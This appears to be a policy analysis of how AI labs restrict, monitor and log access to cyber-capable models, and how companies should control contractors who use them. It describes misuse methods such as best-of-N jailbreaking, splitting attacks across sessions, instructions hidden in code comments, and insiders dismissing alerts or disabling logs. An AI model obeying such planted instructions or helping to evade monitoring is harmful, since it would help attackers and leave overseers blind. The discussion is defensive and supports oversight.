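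OpenAI similarly forbids ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into anything outsiders use, and directs firms that want to do so to a partner programme. That programme began in June, when ITPro reported that partners could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services. OpenAI now lets partners offer managed services or products with a limited workflow and curated output. Partners can use Blue or Red models, depending on the work.

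### Is receiving a patch safer than prompting the model?

The labs' willingness to allow these products depends on an argument Anthropic made in August 2026. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm, and that the risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert.

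Anthropic's Claude Security product gives customers a Mythos model's findings without wider access to the model. A customer picks a code repository, and the model scans it for flaws. The customer gets a list of findings, each with the type of weakness, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. Customers who want help applying a fix have to use whichever models they already have.

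This removes much of what makes direct access dangerous. Someone who can prompt the model directly can rephrase a refused request, split an attack into innocent-looking steps or ask what to do after breaking in. But a customer of Claude Security can't ask for an exploit or tell the model to test its findings on somebody's live server.

But a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. The fix for the old OpenBSD flaw added one check on the start of a range, and a competent programmer who read it would know what sort of value to send to an unpatched machine. Attackers have long compared old and new versions of software to work out what changed. They normally have to wait for the maker to publish the fix, but a customer of a scanning product may see it before anyone else does.

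Anthropic says Claude Security scans code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into a repository. A dishonest customer could do this to look for flaws in a library that thousands of other companies use. A simple ban on outside code wouldn't work because almost every commercial product contains some, so even an honest bank scanning its payment software may learn of such a flaw.

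A customer might also be able to steer the model without a prompt box. The model reads the customer's code, including comments, and someone could hide instructions there. The output could also be misused, because patches often come with a test to show that the bug is gone, and a test that triggers the bug is the beginning of an exploit. A product could reduce this risk by returning only changes to the affected file and running its own checks on them. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task, but gives few details.

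The customer mostly doesn't get help turning a flaw into an attack, and in spring 2026 that step was a large part of the job for an unskilled attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost never turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits, though Mythos Preview often could. A customer who took Mythos's findings to a weaker model would usually have failed to produce a working exploit. This protection shrinks as public models improve, and it may never have stopped experts who can write exploits by hand.

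Anthropic is therefore probably right that the risk is lower, but whether it is "much lower" depends on the customer. Anthropic could measure the risk by giving a red team only the product's output and publicly available models, then counting the working exploits the team produces. If the team produced nearly as many as one with direct access, the product should have the same vetting as Red Team Access.

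Keeping findings secret can also cause harm. Glasswing's early terms limited what its members could share. On 18 May, Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let them warn others who might have the same flaws. Quartz (2026) quotes a letter sent the same day by Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, who argued that no contract should stop a company from "warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He had a good point, because a company that knows about a flaw in a shared library and can't tell the library's other users leaves them exposed. Anthropic's decision means that findings can now reach many organisations it has not vetted. A warning can often name the affected software and a workaround without explaining how to trigger the flaw, which is safer until a patch is out.

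### Who polices the intermediary

A managed service prevents the client from misusing the model, but the provider's staff have the direct access that Anthropic considers riskiest. They also have their clients' code. The lab needs some way to know that a provider attacks only systems whose owners have agreed to the attack.

Anthropic controls providers mainly through their applications and the threat of removal. Providers also accept the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, and in October Anthropic required them to confirm six security commitments. Neither the addendum nor the list of commitments appears to be public, so a client would have to ask its provider what it has promised. OpenAI says its partners' safeguards can include agreed testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work, so a client can't tell from this which ones apply to its own project.

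The lab can detect some misuse from the provider's requests, but it is hard to tell from them whether the provider has permission to test a system. A request to break into a hospital's server looks much the same whether or not the hospital hired the provider, so the lab has to take the provider's word for it. The provider also has a commercial reason to accept a client's claim to own a system without checking it closely.

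A modest fix would be to register each job with the lab before it begins. The provider would list the systems it planned to test, and the client would confirm the list directly to the lab from an email address on its own domain. The lab could then block or question requests aimed at anything else. Clients who want to keep a test secret would dislike this, and it would be clumsy in an emergency, when an incident response team may need to examine a newly discovered system within minutes. The lab could let those teams start at once and confirm within a day. Ordinary penetration tests are usually planned weeks ahead, so sending one more email seems like little extra work.

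## How providers detect misuse and who keeps the records

A trusted-access programme checks an applicant once. After that, the provider (the lab, or a cloud company that hosts the model) has to judge from an account's activity whether the person using it is still someone it approved. To do this, providers want to store prompts and answers for a while. Many customers object, and those who use a model for security work have an extra reason to, because the records can describe unfixed flaws in their own systems.

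### Why one request reveals so little

Someone who steals a tester's login can ask for the same things the tester would. Requests made with stolen keys look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Misuse is even harder to detect on restricted models, because a request for a working exploit, which would be a warning sign on a public account, is routine for a red team. A thief is more likely to stand out by departing from the account's past activity, for example by asking about software the team has never tested.

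Some attacks also look harmless when each conversation is viewed separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or security tools in another. A student could ask either question, but together they could be the start of a break-in.

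Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the filters. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting through (an invented figure), the attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success after 300 tries. A filter that judges each request separately would block about 297 of the 300 but have no record that they came from the same attacker.

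Attackers can also spread an attack over many sessions or accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Anthropic's September threat report, which describes an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### False alarms by session and by account

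Comparing activity across sessions also reduces false alarms. In an illustrative example, a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions in a month, of which 20 are misuse. Its detector catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sessions, or about 1,000 sessions. The sessions come from 5,000 accounts, four of them stolen. If the provider instead applied a detector with the same error rates to whole accounts, it would wrongly flag about five accounts.

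| What the detector judges | Total | Misused | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 20 | 18 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| Accounts | 5,000 | 4 | 3 or 4 | about 5 | 42% |

At half an hour per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 500 hours to check the 1,018 session alarms, but only about four and a half hours to check the nine or so account alarms.

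The comparison assumes that a detector can be as accurate about accounts as about sessions. Flagging every account with at least one flagged session would not achieve this. Accounts average 200 sessions each, so the provider would wrongly flag about 18% of honest accounts, or some 900. If it instead required at least three flagged sessions, it would wrongly flag only about six. It would still catch a stolen account 99% of the time if the 20 misuses were split evenly, five to each stolen account. Simple counting can therefore come close to the assumed accuracy.

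A rule that waits for three flags before acting on an account screens out false alarms only if they fall at random, which they wouldn't among users of a restricted model. A red team writing exploits for its employer might trigger the detector every day, while an account that only checks bug reports might never trigger it. The rule would then mostly pick out the busiest honest customers. The provider would have to compare each account with its own history or with similar accounts, which is harder than counting flags. The rule would also miss a thief who misused each of 20 stolen accounts once.

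A provider could count each account's flags without storing its prompts and still catch the more careless thieves. But there are better reasons than counting flags to keep the text, at least for a while. Neither of Houze's two questions would raise a flag by itself, so the count would stay at zero. And a reviewer who saw three flags would need the text to find out whether they were mistakes.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

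Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs. Regulated firms such as banks and hospitals often insist on it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it did not offer zero data retention for those models and instead required 30 days' retention. The rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), and customers could not opt out. Anthropic already stored the conversations of people on consumer plans.

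By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags text as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

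The strongest early objections came from customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon had promised that prompts would stay within its own systems, where the makers of the models could not see them. For the new models, customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out that this gave each customer a new supplier with access to its data, so customers would have to amend contracts and review the legal basis for every use. He also noticed that Amazon said the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said it would stay in Amazon's environment. Farris thought both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data inside that environment.

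InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes anonymous Reddit comments about the data-sharing rule. A German user called it a deal breaker. A healthcare user had a contract with Amazon for handling patient data, as US law requires, but did not have one with Anthropic. Larger organisations acted on similar worries. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the puzzles.

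Amazon has since changed its terms. Under AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps the Fable data for up to 30 days, handles any human review itself and shares nothing with Anthropic. This addresses the complaint about a new supplier, but not the objection to keeping records at all.

Anthropic has argued well that some storage is necessary, but, as Help Net Security points out, it has not shown that 30 days is the right period. A thief who misused an account once every 16 days would evade the three-flag rule, because no 30-day window would contain more than two misuses, though they would be working very slowly. A 30-day window would have covered the Discord group's entire two weeks of reported Mythos Preview use.

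### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read those interactions.

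OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the customer's prompts and the model's answers in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category of the activity and its severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and send some of them to OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

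Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers. This seems right, since Microsoft had been one of those customers, but the commercial motive doesn't make the design worse.

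*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises a better objection, which also applies to the system Anthropic announced soon afterwards. A promise that employees cannot see the data does not cover the company's software, which has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. The design therefore protects a bank from a curious OpenAI employee, but an intruder who took over the scanning software might be able to read whatever it decrypts. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit.

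### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Most of these customers were big organisations with security departments, so the design may suit a three-person testing firm less well.

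The records stay in the customer's cloud account, where the customer can set the encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems, or in some cases the cloud host's, analyse a rolling window of recent traffic (Anthropic has not said how long) for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. When they find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from the customer's storage or feed into its alert software. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in the customer's records.

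Willing's headline overstates the change by saying that Anthropic dropped its retention requirement. Thirty-day retention is still the default, and even a customer with the new system has records that somebody could steal or a court could demand. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. By August, neither lab had said whether a court could demand logs held by a customer in a lawsuit against the lab.

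### What is in use now

As of early December 2026, the 30-day rule is the only one of the three arrangements that applies to most users of Anthropic's newest models. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec reports that it works for customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, that support for Microsoft's platform is still to come, and that eligible organisations will receive instructions.

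Until they have the new system, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, after which Amazon will keep all the traffic for up to 30 days. A Bedrock customer invited to set up its own storage had about five weeks to do so between the start of the public beta and the end of the exemption.

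The exemption names only Fable models. Anthropic still retains data from the restricted Mythos models for 30 days, and it is unclear whether Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will change that. The payments company FIS, which tests Anthropic's models on its own systems through Project Glasswing, said the new system would expand that work and keep the data in FIS's own account. This suggests that at least some Glasswing members expect the system to cover them.

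OpenAI planned to start its rollout in September and now lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It can then keep their text encrypted on its own servers, where staff cannot read it unless the law requires. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it. These exceptions make the offer less absolute than OpenAI's August announcement suggested. Neither company appears to have published how many customers use its new system.

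### Logs, keys, review and the power to cut off access

| Arrangement | Who holds the logs | Who holds the keys | Who reviews an alert | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, bought directly | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the customer if eligible | Approved Anthropic staff | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon staff | Amazon, or Anthropic by withdrawing the model |
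| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff | The customer for its own users; Anthropic or the cloud host for the whole account |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer for its own users; OpenAI for the whole account |

The table shows Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every option turned on. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so a company could keep its own logs and still let Anthropic's staff check alerts.

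Who keeps the logs affects how much a thief can steal in one break-in. If Anthropic holds the records of about 200 Glasswing members, a single break-in could expose the unfixed flaws of all of them. An intruder would have to break into each member separately if they kept their own records, although some members will be much easier to break into than Anthropic.

When the customer controls the logs, an administrator who can change the access rules or withdraw a key could also stop the provider's monitoring software from reading them. The provider can guard against this by refusing requests whenever its software can't read the logs. Amazon already does something similar under the 30-day rule by having Bedrock block requests to Fable from customers that have set their accounts to zero retention without approval.

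The last two rows differ in what the lab learns. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer, but doesn't appear to have said whether it receives even a count of them. On Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, so Anthropic may see very little.

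This matters most when an attacker has stolen logins from several companies. Suppose the attacker uses one company's account to find a flaw, a second company's to write the exploit and a third company's to plan the break-in. Each company has a third of the evidence and no reason to contact the others. A lab that received three medium-severity signals in the same week might notice the coincidence, but it would struggle to connect them without other evidence. Connecting them would be even harder if the attacker had used one account through Amazon and another through Google.

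### When the customer's own insider is the problem

Customer review works badly if the misuse comes from inside the customer. Most people with access to a restricted cyber model are security staff or their contractors, and security staff would also normally receive the alert. At Trenchant, Peter Williams oversaw the inquiry into a leak he had caused, and the inquiry blamed somebody else. Under customer review, someone in a similar position could open the Safety Case about his own account and mark it as an authorised test.

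A company can also have reasons not to pursue an alert fully, even when nobody is hiding anything. If it reports that a contractor misused the model, it might lose access to a tool it depends on, while the victims of the misuse may all be outside the company. A small firm may have nobody to read the alerts.

The case for customer review is that the customer knows things the lab doesn't. A bank can check within minutes whether it authorised a test, whether an engineer is on holiday or whether a contractor's project ended last month. In the worked example, five of the nine alarms were false, and the bank could clear those up much faster than a reviewer at the lab. Many firms also face strict rules about who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports or information that could move share prices. Their own reviewers, unlike Anthropic employees, already have clearance for this material.

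The customer also has good reason to act when an outsider has stolen a login, since the thief may be reading its code. Customer review would probably have worked reasonably well in the April incident too, if the vendor had received an alert and read it. The contractor presumably wasn't in charge of reviewing alerts, so someone else at the vendor could have asked why a contractor's account was building simple websites.

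Keeping the logs at the lab does not guarantee that anyone will catch an insider. METR wrote in October 2026 that examples withheld from the public had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Customer review seems acceptable for a public model with its filters on, where an insider can do less damage. For a restricted model, the lab should at least know about each alert. OpenAI does this without exposing confidential text by sending itself the alert's category and severity. The lab could then require an answer within, say, a day from someone who doesn't use the model or report to anyone who does. If no answer came, it could suspend that one login without cutting off the rest of the company.

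The lab would still have to take the answer largely on trust. If it doubted the answer, its next step under OpenAI's current terms would be to withdraw zero retention so that its staff could read flagged requests. But OpenAI has to give the customer written notice first, and a dishonest insider who hears about the notice can stop the misuse before staff start reading. An exception that let the lab notify only a senior lawyer or auditor at the company would remove most of that risk.

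## How a company should control and monitor its own third parties

A company knows which tests it has approved for a contractor, and the lab usually doesn't. The company is therefore best placed to notice misuse by the contractor, or by someone with the contractor's login, if it has set up records and alerts beforehand.

Most of the controls a company needs for its third parties existed before restricted AI models. The US standards agency NIST describes them in three documents. Special Publication 800-161 (revised in 2022) covers supply chains, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) covers security as a whole, and Special Publication 800-207 (2020) covers zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the company's network. Private companies can generally choose whether to follow these documents. Banks and other financial firms in the EU must follow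 the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

### The Uber breach as a test case

A breach at Uber in October 2026 is a good test of these controls, although it involved driving licences rather than a restricted model. Uber had set up a cloud storage environment for a supplier to work in. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026), citing Uber's filing in Iowa, reports that attackers got in on 7 October using credentials stolen from the supplier. They took licence images and personal details of 149,346 people. Uber's public notice did not name the supplier, but *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Claims Journal, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that it was Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies.

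Uber said its security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* notes that Uber's own cloud security team managed the environment. Uber therefore can't blame its supplier for the missing alert.

The login succeeded because the credentials were valid, but that doesn't explain why nothing else looked wrong. Someone with a valid login may still connect from an unfamiliar network, work at odd hours or copy far more data than the supplier ever did. Public accounts don't make clear whether Uber had alerts for any of these, or whether the attackers would have triggered them. If they worked from inside the supplier's systems, even the network address would have looked normal.

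### Listing who and what can reach the model

A company should start by listing everyone and everything that can reach the restricted model. The list should name each employee and contractor with a login, each administrator who could create one, and each service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. It should also include every supplier whose product handles the logins or stores a key, such as the sign-in service, the password store and the build pipeline. Each entry should state who is responsible for it, what the account can reach, when the credential was last replaced and when access should end.

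A company that listed only the people who prompt a model would miss suppliers such as Braintrust, which provides tools for evaluating AI systems and stored its customers' keys to their AI providers. SecurityWeek reports that an incident at Braintrust affected at least one customer, and that three others noticed suspicious spikes in their AI use.

A company should export the lists that already exist (the members of the model workspace, the accounts in the sign-in service, the outside apps connected to company accounts) and compare them with its own list every week. Asking each department who has access will miss things, because people forget accounts and don't think of a browser add-on as a supplier. An account that appears only in an export is either missing from the company's list by mistake or should not exist. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* describes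 how an attacker went from an employee's outside AI tool to the employee's Google account and then into some of Vercel's internal systems. An export of connected apps could have revealed the tool beforehand, though somebody would still have had to decide that it was a risk.

A list of third parties prevents forgotten access, but it mostly misses fourth parties, the suppliers that those third parties use. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 23 October attackers hit a cloud company that hosted research machines for Fireworks. The next day, they used it to reach those machines and more customer data. Fireworks' customers could have listed that host only if Fireworks had told them about it. In SP 800-161, NIST asks for an inventory of at least the direct suppliers that pose a cyber risk. DORA goes further and requires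 financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. For services that support critical or important functions, the register must also cover the main subcontractors.

### Deciding who needs it

For each person or program listed, the company should ask which part of the job requires the restricted model. A contractor who only fixes reported bugs needs the report and the affected code, and can usually write the fix with a public model. A manager who reads the results doesn't need a login. Anthropic recommends giving Red Team Access to penetration testers and offensive researchers, Defense Access to the rest of the security team and to developers who do security work, and neither to anyone else.

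Oversight Institute suggests asking whether a vendor needs original identity documents or only the details extracted from them. If Uber's supplier had worked from the extracted details alone, or deleted each image after processing it, the attackers would have found fewer images to take. For work with a restricted model, a bank could similarly give a contractor the code for one payment service instead of its whole codebase.

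Removing unnecessary accounts prevents any leak through those accounts, but it does not stop people who need access from abusing it, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant.

### A bank with 33 places left

Suppose a bank has Red Team Access to Claude, and Anthropic limits this access to 75 users. The bank has 30 in-house testers and 12 account administrators who are not testers. Administrators count toward the limit, so the bank has used 42 places and has 33 left. It also hires an outside firm, whose 20 testers attack the bank's payment systems every spring.

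The bank shouldn't add the 20, even though they would fit with 13 places to spare. Under Anthropic's rules, the bank can add only members of the team named in its application, and the outside firm should apply in its own name.

Keeping the testers on their own firm's account is also safer for the bank. At the illustrative leak rates used earlier, 0.02% a year for an employee and 0.5% for a contractor, the bank's 42 users have about a 0.8% chance of at least one leak in a year. Adding the 20 testers would raise this to about 10%, and any of those leaks could let a thief into the workspace where the bank tests its own systems. The testers would be just as likely to leak a login to their own firm's account, but a thief couldn't use it to get into the bank's workspace, and Anthropic could suspend the firm without interrupting the bank.

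The bank should also consider cutting its administrators from 12 to four. This would free eight places and, more importantly, leave eight fewer people who can give others access.

The outside firm needs Red Team approval before it can apply for approval to use the model for customers. The two reviews together take weeks, so the bank should raise this at least a month or two before the test.

As the client of a managed service, the bank can't expect to read everything the model did on its behalf. It can ask for a record of which systems the firm tested and when, and check this against the bank's own network records.

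DORA requires the largest banks in the euro area to use external testers for threat-led penetration tests, so they can't avoid third-party risk by using only their own staff. These tests are realistic attacks on live systems that selected firms normally have to carry out at least every three years.

### What the contract should require

The bank can't control logins to the firm's account, so it has to rely more on the contract. The contract should name the people who will do the work and require the bank's consent before the firm adds anyone or hands work to a subcontractor. This is meant to prevent a freelancer the client has never heard of from using the model, which may have happened in April. It can't stop a named tester from letting a colleague use their computer. DORA requires a contract to state whether the supplier may subcontract services that support critical or important functions,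 and on what conditions. In SP 800-161, NIST advises organisations to make direct suppliers pass security requirements on to their own suppliers.

The contract should also specify how soon the supplier must report a security incident. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks noticed misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October, a day before the attackers got into Uber's data. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connections. A 72-hour deadline would have permitted roughly this delay.

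If Fireworks had warned every customer on 6 October, Uber might have closed the account in time. This is uncertain, because Fireworks may not have known yet that Uber was at risk, and David notes that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion explains all the incidents. Still, a company should ask its suppliers to phone within, say, four hours of suspecting that someone has stolen credentials to their systems, even if they can't yet tell which customers are affected. Suppliers will dislike this because some warnings will turn out to be false. The company could make it easier by promising not to treat a false warning as a breach of contract.

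The contract should require the supplier to send updates as it learns more and to help with the investigation, because its first notice may be incomplete. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion, which makes workplace software, that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later, Fireworks said the attackers might also have accessed customer data, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Under DORA, a technology supplier has to help a financial firm with an incident involving its service for free or at a price agreed in advance.

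The right to audit lets the client check the supplier's promises. For critical or important functions, DORA requires contracts to give financial firms and their regulators unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. Few companies will send inspectors to every testing firm they use. A cheaper check is to make one unannounced request during each job for an export of everyone who has used the model for that job, and compare the export with the names in the contract. This would probably reveal a problem at a careless supplier, though a dishonest one could edit the export.

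A one-off penetration test may fall outside DORA's contract rules, because DORA defines technology services as ones that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. A bank should include the terms those rules require in the contract anyway. For threat-led tests, DORA separately requires external testers to carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

A contract mainly helps after something has gone wrong. Kovacs (2026), in *FBI Blames Contractor's Missed Patch for ShinyHunters Breach*, reports that the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after a missed software update let the ShinyHunters gang into its jobs site. By then, the breach had exposed personal information about thousands of FBI employees.

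### Individual credentials that expire

Some contractors, such as a specialist who joins the security team for six months, will still need a login to the company's own account, which the lab's terms must allow. Each contractor should have a separate login tied to a hardware key, and each program should have its own short-lived credential. A stolen program credential will then expire soon, and the company can use its records to trace activity to a particular person's login or program's credential. NIST's zero-trust guidance similarly recommends granting access to one resource for one session at a time.

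Short-lived credentials might have protected Uber if the attackers had copied a key one day and used it the next. They would have helped much less if the attackers controlled a machine at the supplier that could keep requesting new credentials. Fireworks has not said how the attackers first obtained its internal credentials.

The system that issues short-lived credentials can also be the weak point. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a breach in which attackers got from a build pipeline into a cloud account by abusing OpenID Connect, a standard that programs often use to prove their identity when requesting such credentials. The company has to specify exactly which programs may request a credential. If it accepts any job from a contractor's build service, anyone who can add a job there can get a credential, but if it accepts only one named job from one code repository,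 an attacker has to tamper with that job.

### A separate workspace and fewer connections

When a restricted model works as an agent, software on the user's side carries out its commands, such as opening files, running scans and connecting to servers. A company can block or record these tool actions if they take place on machines it controls.

Each contractor job should have its own workspace, limited to the people and code for that job. Uber had separated its storage environment in a similar way, so the stolen credentials did not open any other Uber systems. But separation doesn't protect what is inside the workspace, so the company should delete the contents when the job ends.

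Contractors should work on a company-managed laptop or on a virtual desktop, which runs in the company's data centre and sends the contractor only a picture of the screen. This keeps code and keys off personal laptops, which may already have malware on them. A contractor can still photograph the screen, and malware on the contractor's own machine could still capture what they type into the virtual desktop.

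The machine that runs the agent should be able to contact the model, the systems the contractor has permission to test and very little else. This limit would have contained the models in Irregular's tests, but some data could still leave through an approved address. For instance, an agent that can post to a public code-sharing site can publish a secret there. The company can reduce this risk by keeping approved software packages on an internal server, so the agent doesn't need the public site.

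The company should also set its credentials to work only from its own network, though an intruder already inside that network could still use them.

### What to log

For each session, the company should record the user, the device, the job number, the prompts and answers, every tool action and every system the agent contacted. The people using the model, including administrators who also test, shouldn't be able to change or delete these records.

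The list of systems contacted is often more useful than the prompts. A reviewer may need an hour to judge whether a long conversation about a login flaw is legitimate, but a program can check immediately whether a server's address is on an approved list. Prompts matter more after an alert, because they can show what the user was trying to do.

Logs can help attackers too. David reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to storage that held records of its coding agents' work. Some of the records contained credentials, which led to a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Cursor's marketplace served the tampered version for about 11 hours on 29 October. A log of a restricted model's work could contain working exploits as well as credentials. The company should therefore remove passwords and keys automatically before it stores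 the log, keep the log away from suppliers and delete it after a fixed period. Automatic removal will miss some secrets, such as a password typed mid-sentence.

A company's logs do not cover activity outside its systems, so they will not record an attack by a contractor who copies an exploit to another computer and runs it there.

### Comparing use with the job

An alert works best if the company has written down what it hired the contractor to do. Before each job, someone with authority over the systems should fill in a short form with the testers' names, the addresses they may test, the dates and hours, the actions they may take and a spending limit. If the form is machine-readable, software can compare every session with it.

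| Alert | Example | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| System not in scope | The agent contacts an address missing from the job's list | Block the connection and pause the session |
| Outside the test window | A tester approved for 20:00 to 02:00 starts work at 11:00 | Pause the session and phone the tester's manager |
| No open job | A contractor's account becomes active after the project has closed | Suspend the login |
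| New device or network | A login arrives from a computer the company doesn't manage | Refuse it |
| Same login in two places | One account runs sessions on two machines at once without a reason in the job form | Pause both and phone the user |
| Unusual volume | An account reads five times as many files as on its busiest normal day | Pause the account |
| Unusual spending | Use of the model exceeds the job's daily budget | Stop new requests until someone approves them |
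| Work unrelated to the job | A tester's account builds websites for several days | Ask the tester and the manager the same day |
| Weaker monitoring | Someone turns off logging or adds an administrator | Reverse the change and alert a second person |

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework asks organisations to monitor the activity of outside service providers but lets them choose their own alerts. An alert for activity outside the agreed scope should be among the first a company sets up. It requires little judgement and would catch a thief attacking someone else's server, a contractor doing private work and an agent acting on something other than its assigned target.

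A volume alert could have helped Uber. Suppose the supplier normally read 2,000 licence records a day (an invented figure) and the attackers copied all 149,346 at once. A rule that suspended the account at five times the normal volume would have stopped them after 10,000 records, about 7% of the total. But if the supplier regularly processed hundreds of thousands of records in a batch, which is plausible for an AI company, the rule would never have triggered. The company could then have required the supplier to announce each batch in advance.

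Spending alerts are useful against thieves who resell access. Greig, drawing on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and that total charges at some organisations reached $1 million before they revoked the access. Someone who wanted only one exploit from a restricted model might spend too little to trigger an alert.

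The worst gap is misuse within the approved scope. A tester could find a flaw in the bank's payment system during approved hours, on the approved machine, and then sell it without triggering any of these alerts. The company can compare the flaws in the logs with those in the tester's report and ask about any missing from the report. This catches a tester who hides a finding, but not one who reports it and also sells it.

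### Ending access and rehearsing a cut-off

A contractor's access should end automatically on the end date on the job form unless the person responsible renews it, because the people who would otherwise close the account are often busy with the next project and may forget. Closing an account means ending its open sessions, revoking its keys, removing its cloud permissions and deleting any rule that lets the contractor's programs request new credentials. If the company only disables the password, someone already logged in may still have access.

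This stops old accounts from staying open, which may have been part of the problem in April. It doesn't recover files the contractor has copied or limit what they can do through their own firm's account. In the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST asks organisations to plan for what happens after a supplier relationship ends, and DORA requires exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions.

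A company also needs to be able to cut off a supplier in the middle of a job, and it should preserve the evidence before it deletes anything. Fireworks contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, and by the next morning Notion had disconnected its systems. On 4 November Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks. Two days later it learned that customer data might be involved, and it then needed a copy of the affected dataset to work out whom to warn. Fireworks was able to provide one, but if the deletion had destroyed the only copy, Notion might not have been able to tell its customers what they had lost.

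A company can rehearse revoking a supplier's access with a phone call. At an inconvenient time, such as Friday evening, someone phones the person on duty and says that a real supplier's credentials have been stolen. The company measures the time from the call until the supplier's requests fail. The supplier should then try the old credentials, because a control panel can show that a key has been revoked while another server still accepts it. Oversight Institute recommends being able to revoke access within hours and testing this with one vendor. For a restricted model, an hour would be a better target, since a thief might need only one night to get a working exploit.

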